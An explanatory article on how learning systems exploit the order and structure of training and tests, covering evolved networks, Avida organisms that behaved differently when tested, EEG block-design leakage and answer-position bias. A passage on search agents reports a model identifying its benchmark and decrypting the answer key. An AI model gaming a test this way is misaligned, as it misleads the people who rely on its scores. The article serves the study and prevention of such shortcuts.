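# How AI systems exploit the order and structure of training episodes and evaluations

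## How the arrangement of a test can replace the task

Machine-learning systems learn from examples or by trial and error, and developers judge them by their test scores. Both training and testing involve choices about arrangement, such as the order of examples, the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, and when a game ends. These choices often create unplanned patterns, and a system that learns one can score well without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. Researchers have found this problem in evolved neural networks, classifiers of brain recordings, language models, and software agents that use tools on their own. The usual remedy is to randomize the arrangement, which works only in some cases.

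### Food and poison in strict alternation

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill as it learns a new one. They evolved networks by generating 400 at random, scoring each one, copying the better ones with small mutations, and repeating the scoring and copying for 20,000 generations. During its simulated lifetime, each network was presented with food items one at a time and either ate or ignored them. Eating a nutritious item triggered a reward signal, and eating a poisonous one triggered a punishment signal. A network's score was the number of nutritious items it ate minus the number of poisonous ones. The researchers randomly reassigned which items were poisonous so that evolution could not build the answer into the wiring and each network had to learn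 it within its own lifetime.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) records an unexpected result from this work. Networks with almost no connections or internal neurons did well, and seemed to distinguish food from poison while ignoring most of their sensory input. They could do this because food and poison had always been presented alternately, so a network only had to reverse its last outcome.

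The simplest form of the rule is to eat unless the last item gave a reward. Below, it is applied first to ten alternating items, then to ten in an order that coin tosses might produce.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating order | food | poison | food | poison | food | poison | food | poison | food | poison |
| Decision | eat | ignore | eat | ignore | eat | ignore | eat | ignore | eat | ignore |
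| Random order | food | food | poison | poison | poison | food | poison | food | food | food |
| Decision | eat | ignore | eat | eat | eat | eat | ignore | eat | ignore | eat |

On the alternating items, the network makes all ten decisions correctly, eating five foods and no poison. On the random items, it makes only five correctly. It eats four foods and three poisons and leaves two foods uneaten, scoring 1 out of a possible 6. Even that point is luck, since the rule averages zero over many random sequences. It decides from the past alone, which carries no information about the next item.

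The researchers had randomized what the items meant but not their order, and shuffling the order solved the problem. In the published experiment, a network meets four items a day in random order, two nutritious and two poisonous. This balancing keeps a trace of the old pattern, since within a day the item after a nutritious one is still poisonous two times in three. The paper gives the number of possible environments as 25,920, which seems far too low because the calculation multiplies the 24 possible orders of a day by the 30 days of a life. Independent daily shuffles would give 24 to the power of 30 orders, about 2.5 × 10⁴¹. The error is harmless because the larger number makes the sequences even harder to memorize.

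### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with Avida, a program in which digital organisms, short strings of commands, copy themselves, mutate and compete. An organism that performs certain operations on the numbers it receives gets to run faster, and so it copies itself faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve robustness against harmful mutations, so he had to keep them from gaining an advantage by evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system eliminated it. Otherwise the mutant went back to the population.

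Replication rates stayed flat for a while, as planned, and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same numbers, and that organisms had evolved to shut down in response to them. Lehman and colleagues report that the organisms stopped replicating, while Ofria told the magazine Discover (2005) that they stopped processing numbers. In both accounts, the test recorded the mutants as slow, and they sped up once they were back among the others. This did not require the organisms to understand anything. Ofria's filter killed mutants that were fast in the test and spared those that were fast only elsewhere, so it selected for organisms that behaved differently in the two environments.

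He then gave the test environment random numbers from the same distribution as the normal one. That helped, but replication rates kept improving. The surviving organisms now performed the rewarded operations only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its one test, and could still benefit from the operations afterwards. Repeating the test would have caught that organism, since its chance of looking slow ten times in a row is below one in a thousand. Repetition would have been much less effective against an organism that performed the operations one time in twenty, which would pass ten tests about 60% of the time.

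Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This measured replication speed in the environment where faster replication gave organisms an advantage. Random inputs had only removed the cue that identified the test, which was still a separate event that an organism could pass by chance.

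Both stories are first-hand accounts, but they come from a collection whose editors chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising. They show that blind selection can find such patterns, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues report no scores for the alternating networks.

### Terms, and the wider family of shortcuts

An *episode* is one self-contained run of training or testing, such as a network's life among the food items, a mutant's pass through Ofria's test, or an agent's attempt at a task. A *structural regularity* is a pattern in how items are arranged or delivered, rather than in their content, that helps to predict the rewarded answer. The alternation was one, and so were the constant test numbers, which predicted the behaviour that would survive. For *Bad Genius* (2026), researchers built a document-search benchmark so that simple features, such as a short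 filename, a shallow folder or an early place in the search results, mark the documents that hold the evidence. They can change these features without changing the question, the records or the correct answer.

*Independent randomization* makes a new random draw for each order, slot or condition, so earlier draws give no information about later ones. In practice, the draws come from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that computes a random-looking series from a starting number called the *seed*. Ellefsen and colleagues ran each version of their experiment 100 times, each with a different seed. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce every draw, which helps researchers check an experiment but also lets an agent that finds the seed predict the draws.

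Structural regularities are one source of shortcuts, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as decision rules that do well on standard tests and fail when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. The training images always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, and the network learned the positions instead of the shapes. When the shapes moved, it did no better than chance. An ordinary test set could not have exposed this, because it came from the same source and had the same layout. Animals also use shortcuts, as when rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were actually smelling the paint. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) examines why a network takes a shortcut when it could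 also learn the intended solution. It separates how reliably a cue predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, and finds that networks can rely too heavily on an easy cue that is right 85% of the time when a harder one is right 90% of the time. The alternation of food and poison was always right and extremely easy to use, since it required remembering only one outcome.

### When a regularity is exploitable

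Suppose the content of the current item is hidden. Write Y for the rewarded answer, and S for everything else the learner has at that point: earlier items, feedback on them, and structural cues such as slot, length or filename. The regularity is exploitable by a family of learners V when

Iᵥ(S → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | S) > 0

Hᵥ(Y) is the average surprise, in bits, of the best predictor in V without any input, and Hᵥ(Y | S) is the average surprise of the best predictor in V given S. When food and poison are equally common, Hᵥ(Y) is one bit. In the alternating sequence, knowing the last outcome reduces the average surprise to zero, so S provides one bit of information, the maximum possible. In the independent sequence, knowing the last outcome doesn't reduce it, so S provides none.

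*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced this quantity. Classical information theory ignores how much computation it takes to extract information, so by its measure an encrypted message carries a lot of information about the enemy's plans even for a reader who cannot decrypt it. Usable information includes only what the learners in V can extract. A learner that can work out the seed of a pseudo-random order can therefore predict the order fully, while other learners find no pattern in it. A test that was safe for one generation of models may then leak information to the next.

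Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turned the measure into a routine check on datasets, with a tolerance of 0.01 bits because estimates from finite data are slightly off. They tested SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When they hid every word except those the two sentences share, the remaining text still carried 0.289 bits of information about the answer, compared with 0.969 for the full text.

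### Measuring it with part of the input

The usual version of this check is the *partial-input baseline*, the score of a predictor that isn't given the content the task is about. A score above chance means that the predictor can infer some answers from something else. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trace the use of this baseline in tests of visual question answering, where researchers withheld the image, and tests of sentence pairs, where they withheld the first sentence.

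Their own contribution is to train the blind predictor on the test itself. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only language model on four and scored it on the fifth, in rotation. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about space and objects in videos, this training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 without any video frames. One reason is that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge with images, the same training added nothing. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without the images, apparently by drawing on what it already knew about the subjects. A high blind score therefore has at least two possible causes, prior knowledge and patterns in the test, and only the trained baseline isolates what a model could learn from those patterns.

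For software agents, the baseline can be as simple as always picking the same position. Several benchmarks give a model the log of a failed run and test whether it can name the step that caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. In most of the failures the agent gave up, and by convention the label goes to the step where it did so, which comes at the end. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that could be confirmed by replaying the run, and on failures of that kind the last-step rule did little better than chance. The paper proposes reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule that uses only position. This seems the right default for any test of this form, since it requires only the published labels.

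A baseline that scores at chance does not rule out a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a version of SNLI with a code word added to each sentence. Only the two words together identify the answer, so a baseline that sees one sentence can only guess, while a model that sees both can answer without considering what the sentences mean. Cues from order can be missed in the same way. If red items were food in odd positions and poison in even ones, and the reverse held for all other items, neither colour nor position alone would predict which items were food, but the two together would.

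### Weights, context and tools

Partial-input baselines can show that a benchmark contains cues, but not that a given model uses them. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined these two questions separately on another benchmark of failed agent runs. The benchmark's makers had planted one error in each run and then let the agent continue. For one agent system, the steps after the error contained no written reasoning, so the reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% to 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to those later steps, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. General-purpose models without that training had initially scored below 60%, and their scores fell by at most 9 points.

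The fine-tuned models had learned the regularity into their weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts over many episodes. Such a habit persists after the regularity ends. In experiments for *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), researchers planted signals that agreed with the answer throughout training, then broke the link. One signal was whether the final answer fell at an even or an odd position in the model's written reasoning. Another was an intermediate value that the model could copy. With this second signal, accuracy dropped from 100% to 7.0% after the link was broken, and 92.7% of the answers matched the planted signal.

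A learner can also pick up a pattern from the text or events of a single episode, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) offers one account of how this can happen in a transformer, the design behind current language models. It shows that processing a query together with its context is mathematically equivalent to processing the query alone with slightly different weights, even though the stored weights stay the same.

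Experimenters can tell whether a model is using stored knowledge or the current context by making one of them useless. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a small transformer to complete pairs of symbols and tested it with two probes. One used only rare symbols, whose partners the model could find only in the examples just shown. The other used common symbols and left the relevant pair out of the examples, so that only stored knowledge could help. Outside such probes, models usually use both. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies a model that stores fixed transition statistics in its weights and estimates from the current sequence how much each earlier symbol matters. The evolved networks similarly inherited the reversal rule in their wiring and got the last outcome from their current life.

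Randomizing how each episode starts does not remove a pattern within the episode. Suppose a designer tosses a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether food or poison comes first, and then alternates as before. A system can no longer memorize one sequence for every episode, but the reversal rule still gets at least nine of the ten items right, because it can be wrong only about the first.

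Agents with tools can also look the answer up. A public test is the same every time, like Ofria's test numbers, and copies of it circulate on the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined agents that search the web while they answer medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, an agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the items. It was right 97.5% of the time when it had opened a page with both question and answer, and 84.4% of the time when its searches had turned up only traces of the benchmark. The two groups of questions may not be equally hard, however, as this comparison assumes. Across the six benchmarks, contamination inflated scores by at most 4%. Agents can also seek out the answers deliberately. The Decoder reported that in one case Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, worked out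 which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Shuffling the questions or their options would not stop an agent that searches for a question's wording. Wang and colleagues recommend sandboxes that keep the answers out of reach, search records that auditors can inspect, and questions that are private or newly generated.

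## Brain recordings classified by when they were made

The researchers who alternated food and poison could reshuffle the items and run evolution again. In an experiment on people, the order of events becomes part of the recording and can't be changed afterwards. This caused a long dispute over electroencephalography (EEG), which uses a cap of electrodes to measure small voltages on the scalp.

### One class at a time

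In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2016), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues tried to recognize from EEG alone what kind of object a person was looking at. From ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, they took 50 photographs for each of 40 classes, such as pianos and pizzas. Seven people saw each photograph for half a second. A neural network trained on their recordings named the right class about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 2.5%, and the best earlier system had reached 29% with only 12 classes. In the 2017 conference version, with six people and 128 electrodes instead of 32, accuracy rose to 82.9%. The researchers also trained an image classifier to reproduce the network's encoding of the EEG, hoping to transfer human visual abilities to machines.

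The experiment used a *block design*, in which all 50 photographs of one class appeared in a row over 25 seconds, followed by 10 seconds of black screen before the next class. Each person saw each class in only one block, so the time of a recording determined its class. With 40 equally common classes, the class carries about 5.3 bits in the earlier formula, and the time supplies all of them. EEG contains information about time because the voltage drifts as the skin's electrical potential changes and the wearer tires, so recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is looking at.

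The researchers trained the network on 80% of the photographs and kept 10% for validation and 10% for the final test. This kept the test photographs out of the training data, but not the recordings made within seconds of them. If the split was random, a test photograph in the middle of a block had a training photograph of the same class directly before or after it about 96% of the time. A classifier could do very well by matching each test recording to training recordings made at nearly the same time.

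### The same photographs in random order

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, first reanalysed the original data using only a single millisecond of each recording, taken at a random moment while the photograph was on the screen. The original type of network still scored 92.9%. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so one arbitrary millisecond should contain little of it, but it is enough to read a slowly changing voltage.

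The 2017 paper described a filter that removes frequencies below 14 Hz, which would have removed the slowest drift. Spampinato and colleagues later told the critics by email that this was a misprint and that they had not applied the filter. When Li and colleagues removed the slow components and reran the original code, accuracy fell from about 93% to 32%. They also replaced the EEG encodings in the image classifier with random numbers that were similar within each class, and the classifier worked as well as before.

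The published version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, reports recordings from six new people, made with the same photographs and timing. Each person watched all 2,000 photographs twice, once in blocks of a single class and once in random order. Both sets of recordings had 40 blocks of 50 photographs, but the random-order blocks mixed the classes. In a further test on the random-order recordings, the researchers replaced each photograph's true class with the number of its block. These labels are unrelated to the content of the pictures, so the test serves as a partial-input baseline.

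Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues reported each person's scores in *Confounds in the Data* (2022), a rejoinder from the same laboratory. The table shows the range across people for two of the eight classifiers. One is a support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws linear boundaries, applied to unfiltered recordings. The other is a convolutional network applied to recordings filtered to 14–71 Hz. Chance is 2.5% throughout.

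| Order of photographs | What the classifier predicts | Support vector machine, unfiltered | Convolutional network, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class per block | Class | 99.9–100% | 37.8–70.5% |
| Random | Class | 2.5–3.6% | 2.1–2.9% |
| Random | Block number | 99.8–100% | 19.2–84.1% |
| One class per block, tested on another run in the same order (five people) | Class | 2.2–40.5% | 2.3–5.3% |
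| One class per block, tested on another run in a different order (one person) | Class | 2.7–3.3% | 2.2–2.8% |

The classifiers predicted meaningless block numbers about as well as they had predicted real classes in the block design. On filtered recordings, the convolutional network averaged 53.3% for block numbers and 53.4% for classes. Filtering therefore reduces the leak but does not eliminate it. One reason is that the mix of fast and slow activity in EEG changes slowly over time, and no filter removes that change. Ahmed and colleagues write that filtering brought every classifier down to chance in the block design, but their own figures show the convolutional network still above chance.

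Training on one recording and testing on another is not enough if both show the classes in the same order. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2021), Ahmed and colleagues describe a study with this design, which used two sessions per person. The fourth row of the table gives results for unfiltered recordings. For one person, a classifier trained on one run scored up to 42.3% on another run in the same order, while for a different person no classifier exceeded 3.8%. Only one person also watched the blocks in a different order, and the best score for that person fell from 32.9% to 6.7% when the order changed. The signal evidently depends partly on how long a run has been going; the 2021 paper says the EEG "encodes a clock". All of these runs took place in one sitting with the cap left on, so they do not show how much of the effect would carry over to another day.

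### The reply

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues accepted that they had used unfiltered recordings and that drift had inflated the original accuracy, but they rejected most of the other criticisms. They argued that block designs suit EEG because its signal is weak and people respond more consistently when they see the same kind of item repeatedly. Someone who sees fifty dogs in a row will almost certainly notice the category. In the random-order experiment, a new picture appeared every half second, usually from another class, while the brain was still processing the last one.

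Palazzo and colleagues also objected to the length of the new recordings. Li and colleagues had recorded for more than 23 minutes at a time without reporting any breaks, whereas the original experiment had four sessions with rests between them. Palazzo and colleagues said each session lasted about 4 minutes, although the 2016 protocol gives 350 seconds, or nearly 6 minutes. They argued that bored people stop attending to the pictures, which leaves little in the signal except drift.

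Their own analysis kept only fast activity, between 55 and 95 Hz, where they thought drift unlikely to matter. On the original data, their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, still identified 48.8% of the classes, and three other networks identified 22% to 32%. They then ran two checks for drift:

- They applied the trained networks to the black screens between blocks. A network that relied on drift should assign a black screen to the class just before or just after it. The networks did so 3.8% to 9.1% of the time, against a chance level of 5%.
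- They recorded six people watching 1,000 photographs each in random order for about 11.5 minutes, and had the networks predict block numbers. Accuracy was 5.1% to 11.4%.

From this they concluded that drift adds less than 10 percentage points, compared with about 50 in the critics' recordings. They also argued that EEG correlations last a few seconds rather than minutes, which would limit how much the correlations affect an experiment of this length.

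### What the data settle

Both sides accept that 82.9% was too high. Neither could predict the real classes when the photographs came in random order, at least with one or two thousand trials per person. The networks in the reply scored 2.1% to 3.0% on that task.

It matters little for the original result whether the correlation lasts seconds or minutes. A test photograph usually had a training photograph of the same class half a second away, so a correlation of a few seconds was enough to reveal its class. The runs in the same order also show effects on a longer timescale, at least in some people.

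Some of the reply's own results contradict its claim that drift adds less than 10 points. With a 14–70 Hz filter, close to the one the critics used, the convolutional network predicted block numbers with 19.6% accuracy when Palazzo and colleagues trained it on each person separately. When they pooled the recordings of all six people, it reached 15.5% and EEG-ChannelNet reached 15.8%. These scores are 13 to 17 points above the 2.5% that they count as chance. The figure of 50 points doesn't hold for everyone either, since the critics' results ranged from 19% to 84% between people. The inflation depends on the person, the classifier, the filter and probably the length of the recording.

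The reply reports that the convolutional network's margin over chance grew with recording length, from 4.4 points in 4-minute recordings to 17.1 in 11-minute recordings and 50.3 in 23-minute recordings. This fits the argument about boredom and drift, but the first figure comes from the black-screen test and the last from another laboratory, so the recordings differed in more than length.

The black-screen test is also less informative than it seems, because a network that relied on drift could still fail it. The networks were trained only on recordings of people seeing two new pictures a second. A black screen removes that stimulation and changes the rest of the signal, which could be enough to make a network fail.

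Palazzo and colleagues also argued that pooling people's recordings protects against drift, because each person's recordings drift differently. They tested this on data to which they had deliberately added a strong pattern over time. Pooling cut the accuracy of the convolutional network from 66.8% to 8.7%, but it raised that of EEG-ChannelNet from 80.3% to 91.6%. EEG-ChannelNet also produced the 48.8% result, so pooling is weak evidence that drift didn't inflate that result.

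Their point about attention is harder to dismiss. In a 2021 study by Ahmed and colleagues, one man viewed 40,000 photographs in random order over ten sessions, 1,000 from each of 40 classes. Each photograph stayed up for two seconds, followed by a one-second pause. The researchers chose this slower pace because the man had found the original pace tedious and hard to attend to in a pilot run, which partly supports their point. His averaged brain responses in each of the 100 runs were consistent with his watching the pictures.

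The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0% accuracy, where chance is 2.5%. EEG-ChannelNet scored 2.5% and the original type of network 2.2%. Accuracy stopped improving after about half the data. The half-second recordings therefore contain some information about the class, but these methods extract very little of it. The study is limited by having only one subject and by runs that still lasted 20 minutes. The dispute continued in *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs* (Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind, 2023), which repeated a comparison of EEG classifiers on a large dataset without the confound.

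Blocks may still make the brain's response to a category clearer, as Palazzo and colleagues believe. An experiment could check this by showing each class in several blocks, changing the order from run to run, and testing the classifier on runs left out of training. The critics did this with one person and found accuracy at chance after filtering, but they used the long runs criticized in the reply. The original data cannot settle the question, because each person saw each class in only one block. On the evidence so far, drift probably accounts for most of the 48.8%, since EEG-ChannelNet exploits patterns over time very well and has not beaten chance on randomly ordered photographs.

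### Random splits and random presentation

In a block design, randomly dividing recordings into training and test data worsens the leak of timing information, because it puts test trials among training trials from the same block. Holding out whole blocks would prevent this, but if each class has only one block, it would also remove the held-out classes from the training data.

The one remaining option for the original data was to train on five people and test on the sixth. When Li and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to chance. This alone proves little, because EEG differs so much between people that it can identify individuals. A classifier that had truly learned one group's responses to pianos might still fail on a new person.

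They say a block-design experiment leaks under either of two conditions: test trials come from the same block as training trials of the same class, or from shortly before or after them; or the training and test recordings present the classes in the same order. Researchers can avoid both by using a fresh random order for each recording, but they have to arrange this before they record.

Li and colleagues examined 122 papers that classify EEG data and judged about a third to be affected by this leak and another third to be free of it. The remaining papers gave too little detail to tell. About a dozen studies introduced the leak through their own analysis of public block-design recordings whose original use had avoided it. Poor documentation makes such mistakes hard to catch, and Kinahan, Saidi and colleagues (2024) found that machine learning on EEG still had no unified reporting standards.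 To detect this leak, readers need to know both how the data were split and the order in which the pictures appeared.

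## The position of the correct answer in multiple-choice tests

The EEG researchers could not reorder their pictures after recording, but the options of a multiple-choice question can easily be reordered before every test. The problem is still harder than it looks, partly because people use "position bias" for three different things. The first, position bias proper, is a model's preference for a slot, such as picking A whenever it is unsure. The second is a skewed answer key, in which more correct answers are at A than elsewhere. The third is an inflated score, which occurs only when the model's preferred slot is also a common one in the key.

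### What a slot preference does to a score

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's four-option questions and picks A on the rest. If A is correct equally often in both groups, the model's score is 60% plus 0.4 times the percentage of all questions whose correct answer is A.

| Correct answers at A | Score if the model otherwise picks A | Score if it guesses evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70% |
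| 25% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 76% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

With a balanced key, the model that always falls back on A does exactly as well as one that guesses evenly. More generally, let K be the share of answers the model knows, g the share of its guesses that go to each slot, and k the share of correct answers in that slot. Then

score = K + (1 − K) × (g_A k_A + g_B k_B + g_C k_C + g_D k_D)

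The last bracket equals one quarter if either the key or the guesses are spread evenly. Balancing one of them is therefore enough to remove the unearned points, and a test's author controls the key.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, and moved all the correct answers to one position at a time. LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, scored 53.1% on the original test, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. With the answers at A, it beat GPT-3.5-turbo, which had led it by 14 points on the original test. LLaMA-30B's average over the four positions was 53.4%, almost the same as its original score. For all six models in that comparison, the average was within about a point of the original score, because MMLU's correct answers are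 spread roughly evenly across the four positions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in questions from Chilean teachers' exams. Some models avoided D, but their ordinary scores were very close to their averages over the four positions.

The worked example leaves out one effect of a position preference, because its model picks A only when it has no basis for choosing another answer. In a real model, the preference can also override a correct answer that the model would otherwise weakly favor, which lowers the score even when correct answers are spread evenly across positions.

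Counting how often a model picks A is a poor measure of its preference for A, because a good model will pick A often if A is often correct. Zheng and colleagues instead calculated, for each slot, the share of questions with the correct answer there that the model got right, and took the standard deviation of the four shares. They also tested whether models favour a letter, such as A, or a place in the list, such as the first. On MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo mainly favoured certain letters. The standard deviation fell from 5.5 to 1.0 when they removed the letters, but was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters among the places. Several other models still clearly preferred certain places when the letters were removed.

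### Position bias in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with eight newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. The smallest was Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion weights, and the largest of known size was DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. The set also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model took MMLU four times, with every correct answer at A, then at B, C and D. The researchers report the gap between a model's accuracy in its best and worst slots, which would be 40 points for the model in the worked example.

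They prompted the model either to answer directly or to reason step by step first, with either no solved examples or five. For four other languages, they used translations of the test, with 25 questions per subject, step-by-step reasoning and no examples. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | English, direct | English, direct, five examples | English, step by step | English, step by step, five examples | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
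|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
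| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

When the correct answers moved from A to B, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, answering directly after five examples, fell by 56.9 points. Without examples its gap was 15.3 points, so most of the effect came from the examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues note that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed. The extreme case would be a prompt whose example answers are all "(A)".

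Without examples, step-by-step reasoning shrank the English gap in six of the eight models, left it at 3.6 points in GPT-5.2 and widened it from 1.6 to 3.4 points in DeepSeek-V3.2. The general improvement makes sense if models favor a particular answer position when they have no better basis for choosing, since reasoning often gives them one. With five examples, GPT-5.2 was the only model whose gap grew, from 2.2 points when it answered directly to 8.1 when the examples included reasoning. The paper calls the bias with five reasoning examples consistently low, which is true only of the other seven models.

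The paper also concludes that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model is clearly more biased than the rest, but the trend is weak above 8 billion weights. When answering directly in English, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the gap of Qwen3-8B.

A small gap in English did not reliably carry over to other languages. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese but no more than 6.0 in the other three translations, and the paper doesn't explain why. These tests had only 1,425 questions per slot, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about two points. DeepSeek-V4's gaps were barely larger than that, but GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was far larger.

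This gap limits how much a skewed answer key can raise a score. An ordinary score is the average of the accuracies at the four slots, weighted by the share of correct answers in each slot. If 40% of the correct answers were in GPT-5.2's best slot in Chinese and 20% in each of the others, its score would rise by at most 3.1 points. For Qwen3-1.7B with five examples, the rise could reach 8.5 points.

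All the models in the table ran without thinking mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias, but they tested only two, both from DeepSeek. Thinking reduced position bias in DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V4 had little bias without it, and its accuracy fell when thinking was on, perhaps because it overthought easy questions. Thinking also takes more computing and time, which is hard to justify when shuffling the positions of the correct answers makes the bias mostly harmless.

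The paper found a related effect when models had to answer from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The position of that document made an average difference of 4.1 points. Most models did better when it came at the beginning or end than in the middle, whereas in multiple-choice questions models usually did best when the correct answer came first.

### Where skewed keys come from

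People who write test questions tend to hide the correct answer in the middle. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess where*, found that for a single question, test writers preferred middle positions to the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1, and test takers who were guessing preferred the middle just as strongly. Because these preferences match, guessers score better than chance. If writers and guessers both use each middle position three times as often as each end position, a guess on a four-option question is right 31% of the time instead of 25%.

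Professional test makers balance their answer keys, which almost removes the middle bias from real exams, although forced balance can give answers away in another way. Test takers still favor the middle options. About 55% of wrong answers in a typical four-option test fall in the two middle slots, and questions with the correct answer in the middle are easier and separate strong from weak candidates less well. However, *Does the Response Options Placement Provide Clues to the Correct Answers* (2022), a systematic review of educational tests, found that keys are often skewed enough that they might help candidates.

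Language models now write many test questions, and they tend to put the correct answer in some positions more often than others. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write questions on school subjects and on news articles, and five models that process images write questions about pictures. In the school-subject questions, Llama-3.1-8B put 47.9% of the correct answers at A, while Gemini 2.5 Flash put only 11.2% there. Gemini models favoured B and C, much as human writers do, and nearly all the models underused D.

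The model in the worked example would score 79.2% on a test that puts the correct answer at A as often as Llama does, and 64.5% on one that does so as often as Gemini. The difference of almost 15 points would come only from where the test's author tends to put the correct answer. A developer who compares models on automatically written questions should first check how the correct answers are distributed in the answer key.

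Models seem to start choosing the slot for the correct answer before they write any options. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on models' internal activations from when the models were writing the question, and it predicted the slot of the correct answer better than chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, adjusting those activations moved up to about 22% of the correct answers from A to B, while random adjustments of the same size moved 8% to 10%. The intervention sometimes also changed the question or left the wrong option marked as correct, so it is more useful for studying how models place answers than for writing tests.

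When models wrote questions, nine of the ten put the correct answer first more often if the options had no letters, whereas removing labels had usually reduced the preference when models answered questions. Asking for a balanced answer key worked better, especially with larger models and those that reason at length. A developer can also use an ordinary program to shuffle the options after the model has written them, which doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

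### Models that score and compare answers

Position also affects models that evaluate other models. A reward model assigns a number to a response, and developers use these numbers to train language models to give responses that people prefer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions. They put the correct answer in each of the four positions and measured how often it received the highest reward.

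All five models showed some position bias. The standard deviation of accuracy across answer positions ranged from 0.8 points, for one of the newer models on MMLU, to 27.7 points, for the older model DeBERTa on school mathematics. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first over the last. The bias also appeared when the researchers listed the options in an ordinary sentence instead of a multiple-choice format. In that test, the newer model that did best on general reward benchmarks had a 24.3-point difference in mathematics accuracy between questions with the correct answer first and questions with it last.

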